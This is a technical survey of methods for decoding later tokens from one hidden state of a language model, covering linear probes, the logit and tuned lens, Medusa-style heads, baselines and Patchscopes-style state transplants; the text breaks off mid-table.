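# Decoding tokens several positions ahead from one hidden state of a language model

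## What it means to read a later token from a hidden state

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and its developers train it on that task. Yet the vectors it computes along the way also carry some information about tokens further ahead. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Future Lens* with the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", which the model continues with "New". They ask whether the vector that yields "New" also contains "York" before the model runs the step that produces it.

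People build decoders of later tokens for two reasons. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, want to find out how far ahead a model's computation reaches. Engineers want faster generation. If a small module can guess the next few tokens with little compute, the full model can check all the guesses in one pass instead of producing the tokens one by one. The two groups publish accuracies that look alike but often measure different things, so the definitions matter.

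### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector for each token of its input and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) describes each layer as an attention step followed by a feed-forward step. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, while the feed-forward step works on each position separately. Each step adds its result to the incoming vector instead of overwriting it.

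A hidden state, written $h_t^l$, is the vector that the model computes for position $t$ after layer $l$. In GPT-J-6B, the open six-billion-parameter model that Pal and colleagues studied, each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. The model has 28 layers, so a text of 500 tokens produces 14,000 hidden states.

Only the hidden states of the last layer, $L$, turn directly into predictions. The model multiplies $h_t^L$ by a final matrix $U$, the unembedding, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary (50,400 of them in GPT-J). The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, so that they become probabilities:

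$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(U h_t^L)$$

Many models also rescale $h_t^L$ just before this step.

The standard training objective, which *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) takes as its starting point, is to make each actual next token as probable as possible given the tokens before it. In practice this means minimising

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

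At position $t$ this sum has a term for $x_{t+1}$ and none for $x_{t+2}$. (That paper goes on to add the missing terms, training models to predict several tokens from every position. Most of the decoders discussed below work on models without such training.)

Through attention, later tokens indirectly affect how a model learns to compute earlier hidden states. When the model processes position $t+1$, it can read the hidden states at position $t$ and before. A mask stops each position from reading later ones, so $h_t^l$ depends only on $x_1, \dots, x_t$. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) points out that during training, a prediction error at a later position also adjusts the computation at earlier positions, because the later prediction used their hidden states. Training therefore shapes the state at $t$ mainly, but not exclusively, for predicting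 the next token.

During generation, the model picks "New" from $h_t^L$, appends it to the text, and runs again. It then picks "York" from a different vector, $h_{t+1}^L$, computed with "New" as input. Decoding "York" from $h_t$ means predicting it without the second run.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Methods for decoding later tokens grew out of an easier task, reading the next token from a hidden state before the last layer. The simplest method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding to a middle layer's hidden state as though it came from the last layer. For some models, this gives a sensible early prediction that improves from layer to layer.

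For others it fails. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for two models, BLOOM and the small OPT 125M, the logit lens often returned the input token itself in more than half of the layers. Different layers can represent the same information in different ways, and the unembedding fits only the last. Their tuned lens adds a small correction for each layer, a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$:

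$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h + b_l)$$

They froze the model's weights and trained only the corrections. They trained these to match the model's final probabilities instead of the next word in the text, so that training would not reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model lacks. Yom Din and colleagues built a similar tool, using plain linear regression to predict the last-layer state from a middle-layer state at the same position.

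Both tools read $x_{t+1}$ from a state at position $t$. Pal and colleagues used the same construction to read a later token. They fitted a linear map from $h_t^l$ to the last-layer state at position $t+1$, where the unembedding gives $x_{t+2}$.

### Counting the distance

The offset $k$ is the number of positions from the hidden state to the decoder's target token. The next token has $k = 1$, and "York" in the example has $k = 2$.

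Papers number these offsets differently. Pal and colleagues number the tokens from zero, so their $N$ equals $k - 1$. *MEDUSA* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) attaches extra prediction heads to the last hidden state. The model's original head still predicts the next token, so the $j$-th extra head predicts the token at offset $j + 1$. The heads in *Hydra* (Ankner, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024) follow the same pattern, after adjusting for that paper's indexing, which places the most recent state at $t - 1$. *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* (Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch, 2025) counts the next-token head as number one. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses $k$ as defined here.

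| Source | Label in the source | Offset $k$ | Label for "York" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues (Future Lens) | $N$ | $N + 1$ | $N = 1$ |
| Cai and colleagues (Medusa) | head $j$ | $j + 1$ | head 1 |
| Ankner and colleagues (Hydra) | head $i$ | $i + 1$ | head 1 |
| Mehra and colleagues | head $n$ | $n$ | head 2 |
| Ma and Rui | $k$ | $k$ | $k = 2$ |

It is easy to miscount token positions by one, and doing so can make comparisons misleading. Medusa's second head predicts the third token ahead, so comparing it with the second head of Mehra and colleagues, which predicts a nearer token, would make Medusa look worse than it is.

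### Marginal and conditional decoders

Decoders for the same offset can differ in what they receive. A marginal decoder receives the hidden state and nothing else, and estimates

$$p(x_{t+k} \mid h_t).$$

A conditional decoder also receives the tokens in between:

$$p(x_{t+k} \mid h_t, x_{t+1}, \dots, x_{t+k-1}).$$

At $k = 1$ there are no tokens in between, so the two are the same. When $k \geq 2$, they can differ greatly. For example, suppose a text breaks off before the name of a city. The next token is "New" with probability 0.6 or "Los" with probability 0.4. "York" follows "New" with probability 0.9, and "Angeles" always follows "Los".

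A marginal decoder predicts the token at offset 2 with no way to determine which city the text will name. The probability of "York" is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, the probability of "Angeles" is 0.4, and the other tokens that can follow "New" share the remaining 0.06. The best guess is therefore "York", which is right 54% of the time, and further training cannot improve on that accuracy.

A conditional decoder receives "New" or "Los" before it answers. After "New" it picks "York" and is right 90% of the time; after "Los" it picks "Angeles" and is always right. Its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 94%. This is 40 points higher than the accuracy of the decoder that doesn't receive the token, and the whole gap comes from that token because both decoders use the same probabilities.

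The sum behind the marginal figure has a general form, which Mehra and colleagues write out for offset 2:

$$p(x_{t+2} \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{y} p(x_{t+2} \mid x_{\le t}, y)\; p(y \mid x_{\le t})$$

Here $y$ ranges over every token that could come in between. The gap narrows when one $y$ has most of the probability. If "New" had probability 0.99 in the example, the marginal decoder would score 89.1% and the conditional one 90.1%. In translation, the source sentence leaves fewer candidates for each next word, which is one reason why Mehra and colleagues find it easier than open-ended writing at offset 2.

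Medusa's heads are marginal, and so are the linear probes in *LightMTP* (2026), which are small predictors trained on frozen hidden states for every offset from 1 to 20. Hydra's heads are conditional, since each one also takes the previously drafted tokens as input. Future Lens uses both kinds. Its linear maps receive only the hidden state, while its other methods copy the state into a second run of the model on an unrelated prompt, where Pal and colleagues append the tokens in between. When these other methods score higher than the linear maps at $k = 2$, part of the difference may come from the extra token.

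Accuracy also depends on where the tokens in between come from. The 94% in the example requires supplying the correct ones, which is known as teacher forcing. If the conditional decoder instead receives its own best guess, "New", it predicts "York" every time and its accuracy falls back to 54%. A drafting module also has to use its own guesses whenever it predicts several tokens beyond the existing text.

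Marginal guesses can also form an impossible sequence when combined. If "York" followed "New" with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9 in the example, its overall probability would be 0.36, below the 0.4 for "Angeles". The best guess at offset 1 would still be "New", so combining the two best guesses would give "New Angeles", which has probability zero.

Researchers in machine translation met this problem early. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017) gives the example of "Thank you", which can be translated into German as "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank". A system that chooses each word independently cannot allow both without also allowing "Danke Dank". *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that even exact marginals, multiplied together, generally do not give the true joint distribution when the tokens depend on one another.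 Modelling the joint distribution directly is impractical because, as *Set Block Decoding is a Language Model Inference Accelerator* (2025) notes, even two tokens require a probability for every pair in the vocabulary. For GPT-J, that is about 2.5 billion numbers per position. Systems that draft from marginals therefore pass their guesses to the full model for checking.

### What counts as a correct answer

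The most common measure is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the target token is among the decoder's k most probable candidates. This k is unrelated to the offset. Mehra and colleagues report top-5 accuracy, and *LightMTP* reports top-1. The choice of k can hide the differences being studied. In the original city example, the marginal decoder's top two candidates are "York" and "Angeles", so its top-2 accuracy is 94%, the same as the conditional decoder's top-1 accuracy.

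Precision@k sounds like the same measure but reverses the roles of the decoder and the model. Yom Din and colleagues defined it for their work on middle layers, and Pal and colleagues adopted it. It counts the decoder's first choice as a hit if that token is among the *model's* k most probable tokens at the target position. A larger k makes the test more lenient by accepting more answers. In the early layers of GPT-2, Yom Din and colleagues' linear maps scored between 28% and 45% at k = 1, and between 62% and 82% at k = 10.

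Their other measure, surprisal, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the decoder's first choice, so lower is better. If the decoder answers "York" and the model gives "York" a probability of 0.9, the surprisal is about 0.1 (in natural logarithms). For an answer with a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. Surprisal therefore distinguishes a near miss from nonsense, while accuracy counts both as wrong.

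Precision@k and surprisal compare the decoder with the model's output, while the top-k accuracies in *LightMTP* and in the work of Mehra and colleagues compare it with text that exists independently of the model under test. A decoder can do well on one comparison and poorly on the other. In the city example, the decoder that always answers "York" is right 54% of the time against real text. If the model instead chooses its most probable token at each step, it always continues with "New York", so the same decoder is always right. Ma and Rui trained their probes on continuations that the models had produced this way. The preceding text fully determines such a continuation, so uncertainty about the next token no longer limits how accurate a marginal decoder can be.

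A map can also be trained on one target and scored on another. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) studies the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the sound of the following word. The paper trains a Future Lens map to match the model's output distribution, then scores it by whether the word actually in the text is among the map's top candidates.

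The choice of test positions can change a score as much as the choice of target does. Pal and colleagues kept only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. In the city example, this filter would discard every text that continues with "Los", since the model's first choice is "New". A decoder that always answers "York" would then score 90% against real text instead of 54%.

### Why a score needs an n-gram baseline

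Some tokens are easy to guess without any hidden state. Commas and the word "the" are so common that a predictor that always guesses the most frequent tokens will be right a fair number of times. This predictor is called a unigram baseline because it uses only the counts of single tokens. A bigram baseline uses counts of pairs and picks the token that most often follows the previous one.

Ma and Rui show why probes should be compared with a unigram baseline. They trained linear probes on ordinary text at several offsets in three models and measured top-5 accuracy. At $k = 8$ the probes still predicted some tokens correctly, but their accuracy matched the baseline at every layer, so they did no better than guessing from token frequencies alone. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained probes on text from an artificial grammar with 32 tokens, where random guesses are sometimes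 right. These probes clearly beat random sampling only for the immediate next token.

A bigram baseline is the stricter test at offset 2, because a probe can learn bigrams itself. Suppose the hidden state at $t$ encodes "New", the model's next token. A probe trained on thousands of examples can learn to answer "York" whenever the state encodes "New", and it will be right even if the model stored nothing about "York" at that position. Wu and colleagues warn more generally that probing overestimates the information in a network when the probe learns to do the task itself. For GPT-J, Pal and colleagues counted token pairs in 900,000 documents and found that the resulting bigram predictor reached 20.1% at $k = 2$. A decoder that scores 25% on the same test beats the bigram predictor by about five points.

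The comparison matters even more for a conditional decoder, because it receives the preceding token as input. In the city example, a lookup table that maps "New" to "York" and "Los" to "Angeles" would score 94% without using the hidden state.

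## Linear probes for the second, third and fourth token ahead

One can test whether a hidden state carries information about a later token by training a linear map on many examples and counting how often it predicts that token. Pal and colleagues did this on GPT-J-6B with two kinds of map, both marginal decoders.

### Two maps from the same state

The vocabulary probe goes straight from the hidden state to a score for every token. For a state from layer $l$ and a target at offset $k$, it multiplies the state by a trained matrix $W$ and applies the softmax:

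$$\hat{p}_{t+k} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_{l,k}\, h_t^l)$$

$W$ has one row for each of the 50,400 tokens in the vocabulary, and each row has 4,096 weights, one for each number in the hidden state. The score for "York" is therefore a weighted sum of those 4,096 numbers. Training adjusts the weights to bring the resulting probabilities close to those GPT-J computes at the later position.

The hidden-state probe takes a detour. It first predicts the last-layer state from which the model will produce the target token, then applies the model's own unembedding $U$ to that prediction:

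$$\hat{h}_{t+k-1}^L = A_{l,k}\, h_t^l, \qquad \hat{p}_{t+k} = \mathrm{softmax}(U \hat{h}_{t+k-1}^L)$$

The index is $t+k-1$ because the model produces each token from the state one position earlier. For "Madison Square Garden is located in" and $k = 2$, the probe takes the state at "in" and predicts the last-layer state at "New", which $U$ should turn into "York". Training changes only $A$, which has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 17 million, compared with about 206 million in $W$.

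If $W$ equals $UA$, the two probes give the same output (leaving aside the rescaling that GPT-J applies just before $U$). So the vocabulary probe can express everything the hidden-state probe can, and more. The hidden-state probe has the advantage that it doesn't have to learn each token separately, because $U$ already contains a row for every token, including those that never appear in the probe's training data.

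Pal and colleagues trained a separate probe of each kind for every layer and every offset from 1 to 4. With 28 layers, that makes 112 vocabulary probes and 112 hidden-state probes.

### Data and scores

The text came from the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection used to train GPT-J. Pal and colleagues sampled 100,000 token positions for training and another 1,000 for testing, with a little over 500 tokens of preceding text on average. They kept only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. GPT-J continued the text from each test position by always choosing its most probable token. A probe was correct when its top prediction matched the token that GPT-J produced at that offset.

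Pal and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent, for each method at its best layer:

| Offset $k$ | Hidden-state probe | Vocabulary probe | Bigram baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0 | 85.7 | not reported |
| 2 | 29.2 | 27.5 | 20.1 |
| 3 | 19.0 | 19.4 | not reported |
| 4 | 15.8 | 14.7 | not reported |

The probes' scores drop sharply between offset 1 and offset 2, then decline more slowly. From offset 2 onwards, the learned prompt from the same paper, a conditional decoder, does much better than either probe. The misses cannot be due to the many ways ordinary text can continue, because the target is GPT-J's own most probable continuation. Either the single hidden state lacks the information needed to predict these tokens, or it contains that information in a form the probes failed to extract.

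The test set has only 1,000 tokens, so a score near 29% has a margin of error of almost three points in either direction. The two probes never differ by more than 1.7 points at offsets 2 to 4, so neither is clearly better there. Each figure is also the best of 28 layers, and picking the maximum favours layers that scored well on these tokens by chance. The breakdown by token type relies on even fewer tokens. Numerals made up only 24 of the test positions (2.4%). After numerals, at layer 14 and offset 2, the vocabulary probe scored 12.5% (three correct predictions) and the hidden-state probe 16.7% (four).

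The probes' wrong guesses are often tokens to which GPT-J gives a very low probability. At offset 2, the average surprisal was 14.1 for the hidden-state probe and 15.3 for the vocabulary probe. A surprisal of 14.1 means that GPT-J gave the probe's choice a probability of about one in 1.3 million if the logarithm is natural, or one in 18,000 if it is base 2. The surprisal is high partly because GPT-J computes its probabilities after processing the token in between. If that token is "New", then "Angeles" gets a high surprisal even if it was a sensible guess one position earlier.

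### Whether the probes had enough data

The vocabulary probe may have scored low because 100,000 examples were too few to train its 206 million weights. The results at offset 1 allow a check, because at the last layer the hidden-state probe's input and target are then the same vector. A map that returns its input unchanged would be perfect, and the vocabulary probe would be nearly perfect with $W = U$. The table gives the best score over all layers, so at the last layer the trained hidden-state probe reached at most 98.0% and the trained vocabulary probe at most 85.7%. The vocabulary probe's shortfall of about 14 points therefore came from training, since a linear map could have recovered the information.

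The shortage of training data is somewhat less severe than the total number of weights suggests, because each token's score depends on only 4,096 weights and every training example helps to set them. Examples in which a given token is likely are much scarcer. There are about two training positions per vocabulary token, and common words take up most of them, so many tokens are never the right answer in training. Training on GPT-J's full probabilities helps a little, because the probe also learns from tokens that GPT-J ranks second or third.

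Later studies used far more data. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) trained vocabulary probes on Llama-2-7b to recover the previous tokens, the current one and the next one. *LightMTP* sampled up to two million positions for each offset and trained on four fifths of them.

| Study | Training positions per probe | Vocabulary size | Positions per vocabulary token |
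|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | 100,000 | 50,400 | 2 |
| Feucht and colleagues | 428,000 | 32,000 | 13 |
| *LightMTP* | up to 1.6 million | 32,768 | up to 49 |

The vocabulary probe and the hidden-state probe score about the same at offsets 2 to 4, which is some evidence against a shortage of data being the vocabulary probe's main problem there. If it were, the hidden-state probe should be well ahead, as it is at offset 1, because it has a twelfth of the weights and a ready-made unembedding.

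The hidden-state probe may have a handicap of its own, which would make that comparison inconclusive. It is trained to predict a whole vector, much of which may have no bearing on which token scores highest. Fitting it by least squares also pushes its prediction toward an average when the hidden state is compatible with several continuations. Suppose the later state gives "York" a score of 10, "Angeles" 0 and "the" 7 with probability 0.6, and "York" 0, "Angeles" 10 and "the" 7 with probability 0.4. The average state gives "York" 6, "Angeles" 4 and "the" 7, so the probe predicts "the", which is not the top choice in either case.

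Pal and colleagues describe their sample of 100,000 tokens as relatively small. Training the same probes on increasingly large samples would show where accuracy levels off. They report only one sample size, so their scores at offsets 2 to 4 are best taken as lower limits on what a linear map could extract.

### Easy positions and the bigram baseline

The choice of positions, by contrast, raises the scores. A model predicts the next token correctly more often in the middle of a word, a set phrase or a passage of boilerplate than at the start of a new thought, and in such places the token after that is usually easy too. For example, the accuracy of Pal and colleagues' learned prompt at offset 2 was 26% where GPT-J's confidence in its next token was below 30%, and 95% where that confidence was above 90%. Keeping only positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly therefore favours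 those where it was confident. GPT-J may also have memorised some of the passages, since it was trained on the Pile. An average over all positions would probably be lower than 29.2%.

The filter also makes it easier for a probe to imitate a bigram table. GPT-J's top prediction is the actual next token at every test position, and the hidden-state probe can recover that prediction from the hidden state in 98% of cases at its best layer. The bigram baseline estimates how accurate a probe could be by imitating a bigram table. The hidden-state probe beats this baseline by 9.1 points and the vocabulary probe beats it by 7.4, both too large to be noise from a sample of 1,000.

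Part of that lead may come from something other than information about the second token. The hidden state also encodes the current token, so a probe can learn which token follows a given pair. Counts of three-token sequences would therefore have been a stronger baseline. The probes were also trained on GPT-J's own outputs at positions that passed the filter, while the baseline used raw counts from the Pile. Since the test measures agreement with GPT-J at filtered positions, the probes' training data matched the test better, though there was much less of it.

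There is no baseline for offsets 3 and 4. Punctuation marks made up 19% of the tokens that GPT-J produced at offset 4, so a probe that often predicts commas and full stops will get some tokens right without using the hidden state. A unigram baseline like the one Ma and Rui used would show how much of the 15.8% remains after accounting for such guesses.

### What a linear map can miss and what a flexible one can add

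When GPT-J predicts the token at offset 2, it takes the token in between as input and runs all 28 layers again, with access to every earlier position. The probe replaces this with one matrix multiplication, so it can recover only information that a weighted sum can extract.

Some information fails that test even when the state contains all the ingredients. Suppose a text records true-or-false answers and then marks them. The hidden state encodes the pupil's answer $a$ and the correct answer $b$, each as 0 or 1, and the token to predict is "right" if they match and "wrong" if they don't. A linear probe's preference for "right" over "wrong" has the form

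$$s(a,b) = w_a a + w_b b + c.$$

For the probe to be correct in all four cases, $s(0,0)$ and $s(1,1)$ must be positive, while $s(0,1)$ and $s(1,0)$ must be negative. But $s(0,0) + s(1,1)$ and $s(0,1) + s(1,0)$ both equal $w_a + w_b + 2c$, which can't be both positive and negative. The probe will therefore get at least one case wrong however much data it is trained on, so a low linear score does not show that the state lacks the information.

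A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which puts a nonlinear step between two matrices, can solve this example easily. *Internal Planning in Language Models* used two-layer MLPs as probes and notes that a linear probe is a special case of an MLP. The best possible MLP probe therefore does at least as well as the best possible linear probe on the same inputs and targets. However, a trained probe can fall well short of the best possible one, as GPT-J's vocabulary probe did at offset 1.

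The MLP can compare $a$ and $b$ itself, so even if it correctly predicts "right", the state may contain only $a$ and $b$, and the model may not have compared them yet. *How Much is Left?* (2026), which predicts how many tokens remain in a model's output, uses a single linear layer because it cannot compute the target from weak features.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, offers a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. A control task gives every word type a fixed random label, so the probe can only succeed by memorising the labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents it as the standard check. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLPs at similar accuracy in part-of-speech tagging.

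Control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe, so subtracting it does not correct for the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran the control task on a model with random weights and found substantially lower accuracy than with a trained model. A trained model's hidden states evidently make even random labels easier to learn, perhaps because they keep different words well apart.

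One could apply the same idea to the bigram problem by assigning every vocabulary token a random partner and training a probe to predict the partner of the next token. The probe's accuracy would measure how much of a table of token pairs it can learn when the state contains no information about the second token of a pair beyond the identity of the first.

### Forecasting the word after "a" or "an"

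A language model must choose between "a" and "an" before it produces the next word, and the right choice depends on how that word sounds, not just how it is spelled ("an hour", "a university"). *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, by Kim and Lee, tests whether the hidden state just before the article already predicts the word after it.

Their probe follows the design of Pal and colleagues' hidden-state probe at offset 2. If $t$ is the position from which the model predicts the article, the probe maps $h_t^l$ to an estimate of the last-layer state at the article itself, from which the model predicts the following word:

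$$F_l(h_t^l) = A_l h_t^l + b_l$$

The training objective differs in one respect that matters. Instead of asking the map to approximate the later vector, Kim and Lee pass its output through the model's final rescaling and unembedding, written $D$, and compare the resulting probabilities with the model's own:

$$\mathcal{L}_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(P_{t+1} \,\|\, D(F_l(h_t^l))\right)\right]$$

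$P_{t+1}$ is the model's distribution after it has read the article. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. Errors in the vector therefore count only if they change the predicted probabilities. Kim and Lee also require $A_l$ to be orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect the state but not stretch it. They use this constraint because they need to invert the map in a later experiment. Maps without the constraint reached the same peak accuracy.

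They ran the test on the instruction-tuned versions of three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-1B. The examples came from Wikipedia, each with one sentence of preceding context. They kept only examples where the article *and* the word after it were both the model's top prediction, which is a stricter filter than Pal and colleagues used. For each model they used 90,000 examples for training and 10,000 for testing, with equal numbers of "a" and "an" overall.

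The control used the same kind of context, the same filter and the same sample sizes, but with a randomly chosen word in place of the article. In one example, the word is "atomic", in a passage about sub-atomic particles, and the probe has to predict "particles" from the hidden state before "atomic".

In the late layers of all three models, the word after the article was among the probe's top five candidates about 90% of the time at the peak, far more often than in the controls. Kim and Lee repeated the test on a much larger English model and on French and Italian models, where the form of the article also depends on the next word. The peak top-5 accuracies, in percent, were:

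| Model | After the article | Random-word control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B (English) | 81.8 | 45.1 | 36.7 |
| Lucie-7B (French) | 94.8 | 57.0 | 37.8 |
| Minerva-7B (Italian) | 91.4 | 36.9 | 54.5 |

The 90% is not directly comparable with Pal and colleagues' 29.2%, so the difference doesn't show that newer models look further ahead. The 90% figure allows five guesses and the 29.2% figure only one, and Kim and Lee discarded every example in which the model failed to predict the second token. The controls show how much these choices help, since the Llama-70B probe succeeded 45.1% of the time even after a random word.

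The difference between the two columns is more informative than either column alone. The five guesses, the strict filter, the amount of training data and the probe's ability to learn patterns are the same in both columns, so none of them can explain the gap by itself. An average over all text provides no such comparison, and it mixes places where anticipating the second token would help the model with places where it wouldn't. A score of 29% could therefore mean a weak forecast everywhere or a strong one in a few places.

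The bigram shortcut is a poor explanation here too. "Particles" is a good guess after "atomic", but thousands of words can follow "a". The shortcut should therefore help the controls more, yet they score lower.

The match isn't perfect, though, because the filter selects different kinds of text in the two conditions. The word "a" gives little information about the next word, so a model can predict that word correctly only when the earlier context makes it likely, and that context is available before the article. After "atomic", the model can predict "particles" correctly largely because of "atomic". Some of the gap could therefore arise even if choosing an article required no forecast. A control using "the" would help separate the two explanations, because "the" also gives little information about the next word but is spelled the same whatever follows.

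Ma and Rui made another comparison using rhyming couplets. They trained some probes to predict the second line's rhyme word from the line break, and others to predict it from positions inside the second line. In the largest model of each of the three families they tested, the probes at the line break were more accurate, even though a probe that relied on short word sequences should do better inside the line, closer to the rhyme word.

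## Transplanting a hidden state into a fixed or a learned prompt

A linear probe uses one matrix multiplication to turn a hidden state into a later token. GPT-J has 28 layers, and its weights encode much about which words follow which. Pal and colleagues therefore also tried using GPT-J to do the decoding. They copied a hidden state from one text into a run of the model on an unrelated prompt, then checked whether the model continued as it had in the original text.

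### Copying a state into an unrelated prompt

GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". To test whether the hidden state at "in" carries information about that phrase, one can transplant it into the prompt "Tell me something about". At layer 14, for example, the steps are:

1. Run GPT-J on "Madison Square Garden is located in" and save the 4,096 numbers that it computes at "in" after layer 14.
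2. Start a second run on "Tell me something about". After layer 14, overwrite the state at the last word, "about", with the saved one.
3. Let layers 15 to 28 run as usual and read off the prediction. If the transplant works, it is "New".
4. Append "New" to the second prompt and check whether the model predicts "York". Then append "York" and check for "City".

The second run's input does not include the words "Madison Square Garden", and the prompt "Tell me something about" does not make GPT-J especially likely to mention New York. So if GPT-J outputs "New" at step 3, the information came from the transplanted state.

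Write $G$ for the model, which takes a sequence of tokens and returns probabilities for the next one, and $c_1, \dots, c_m$ for the tokens of the second prompt. The prediction at offset 1 is then

$$\hat{p}_{t+1} = G(c_1, \dots, c_m \;\|\; h_m^l := h_t^l),$$

where the part after the double bar is the overwriting. For later offsets, the tokens in between follow the prompt:

$$\hat{p}_{t+k} = G(c_1, \dots, c_m, x_{t+1}, \dots, x_{t+k-1} \;\|\; h_m^l := h_t^l)$$

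The second run receives the correct preceding tokens from GPT-J's continuation of the original text, even if it predicted different ones. At $k = 3$ the model receives "New York" and only has to add "City". The transplant is therefore a conditional decoder with teacher forcing, while the linear probes are marginal decoders, which predict each token from the hidden state alone.

The appended tokens can attend to the transplanted state only in the layers above the transplant, because each layer's attention is computed from the hidden states that the layer below produced. With a transplant at layer 14, the position of "New" attends to the ordinary state of "about" in layers 1 to 14 and to the transplanted state from layer 15 upwards.

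Pal and colleagues tested four fixed prompts, which need no training. One is a request, "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", followed by an opening quotation mark. Two others introduce a list: "The multi-tokens present here are" and "The concepts in this hidden state listed are:". The last starts with the marker that separates documents in GPT-J's training data and continues "This state is describing about the following concept:".

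### Patchscopes and SelfIE

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, turned the transplant into a general recipe. The user picks a state to read, a function $f$ to apply to it, and a place to write the result, which can be any layer and position of another prompt or even of another model:

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{l^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^l)$$

The bar marks the second run, and $i^*$ and $l^*$ are the position and layer that the user overwrites there. In Future Lens, both runs use the same model and layer, and $f$ leaves the vector unchanged. The logit lens also fits the recipe, since it writes a middle-layer state into the last layer. The prompt has no effect there because only the unembedding remains.

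One of the prompts that Ghandeharioun and colleagues used consists of repeated-token examples, such as "tok1 → tok1; tok2 → tok2", followed by a placeholder whose state the transplant overwrites. The examples lead the model to print the token that the transplanted state represents. They tested this prompt on four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, including GPT-J. From layer 10 upwards, it recovered the model's next token more often than the logit lens or a trained linear map did. These results are for offset 1, so they don't show whether a better handwritten prompt would also recover "York".

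Other prompts ask the model to describe what the state refers to. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, on "Diana, Princess of Wales" and transplanted the last token's state into such a prompt. With the state from either of the first two layers, the model described Wales ("Country in the United Kingdom"). With the state from layer 4, it described a title held by queens, and with the state from layer 6, it described Diana herself, including the years of her birth and death.

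The dates in that last description may not have been in the transplanted state. A state that only identifies Diana would be enough, since the remaining layers can add what the model knows about her. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn of this possibility. A successful transplant shows that the rest of the model can produce the output from the state, not that the state stored all of it. David Bau, who leads the group behind Future Lens, similarly imagines the state as a compact pointer that the model looks up in its weights and expands into a phrase, in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Opening AI's Black Box*.

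Longer outputs have another problem, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues call placeholder contamination. When a transplant happens at a high layer, later tokens still attend to the original placeholder in all the layers below. In their tests, the descriptions matched Wikipedia increasingly well over the first five layers and then slowly got worse, and they suggest contamination as a possible reason. Contamination can also occur in Future Lens when the second run continues past its first token.

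*SelfIE* (2024) likewise uses a model's own text generation to explain its hidden states in ordinary language. It also proposes using hidden states to control how a model reasons.

### Training the prompt

A fixed prompt may fail even when the hidden state contains the information, because the prompt doesn't lead the model to use it. Pal and colleagues therefore trained soft prompts to do this. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors used in place of word embeddings. The vectors can have any values, so they need not correspond to real words.

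They used ten vectors for each layer, which makes 40,960 trained numbers. The hidden-state probe has about 410 times as many and the vocabulary probe about 5,000 times as many. The transplant goes into the last of the ten positions, at the layer for which they trained the prompt. Training makes the second run's probabilities match those of the original run. For a prompt trained at offset 2, the objective is

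$$\min_{c_1, \dots, c_{10}} \mathrm{KL}\left(\hat{p}_{t+2} \,;\, p_{t+2}\right).$$

Here $p_{t+2}$ is GPT-J's distribution after the original text plus "New", and $\hat{p}_{t+2}$ is its distribution after the soft prompt plus "New", with the transplant in place.

Each training step calculates how a small change to each of the prompt's 40,960 numbers would change the KL divergence. The calculation runs backwards through GPT-J's layers, but training changes only the prompt, not GPT-J's weights. In prefix tuning, an earlier method for training such prompts, a small temporary network produces the vectors during training. Pal and colleagues instead adjusted the vectors directly and found that this worked significantly better.

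They trained each prompt on 10,000 token positions, a tenth of the linear probes' training set. In the interview, Bau takes the small training set as a sign that training brings out an ability GPT-J already has. The soft prompt's closest match in real words was gibberish, so it doesn't help explain how the prompt does this.

Pal and colleagues also trained prompts for the other offsets. Those trained at offset 2 worked best overall and did surprisingly well at offsets 3 and 4, while those trained at other offsets did poorly at offset 2. Pal and colleagues don't explain the asymmetry. It may arise because a prompt trained at offset 4 always receives three correct tokens and can reduce its error by relying on them, whereas a prompt trained at offset 2 has to rely more on the hidden state.

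### Accuracy at offsets 1 to 4

The table gives the best result over all layers. Accuracy is in percent, and lower surprisal is better.

| Offset $k$ | Correct tokens supplied | Learned prompt, accuracy | Fixed prompt, accuracy | Learned prompt, surprisal | Fixed prompt, surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
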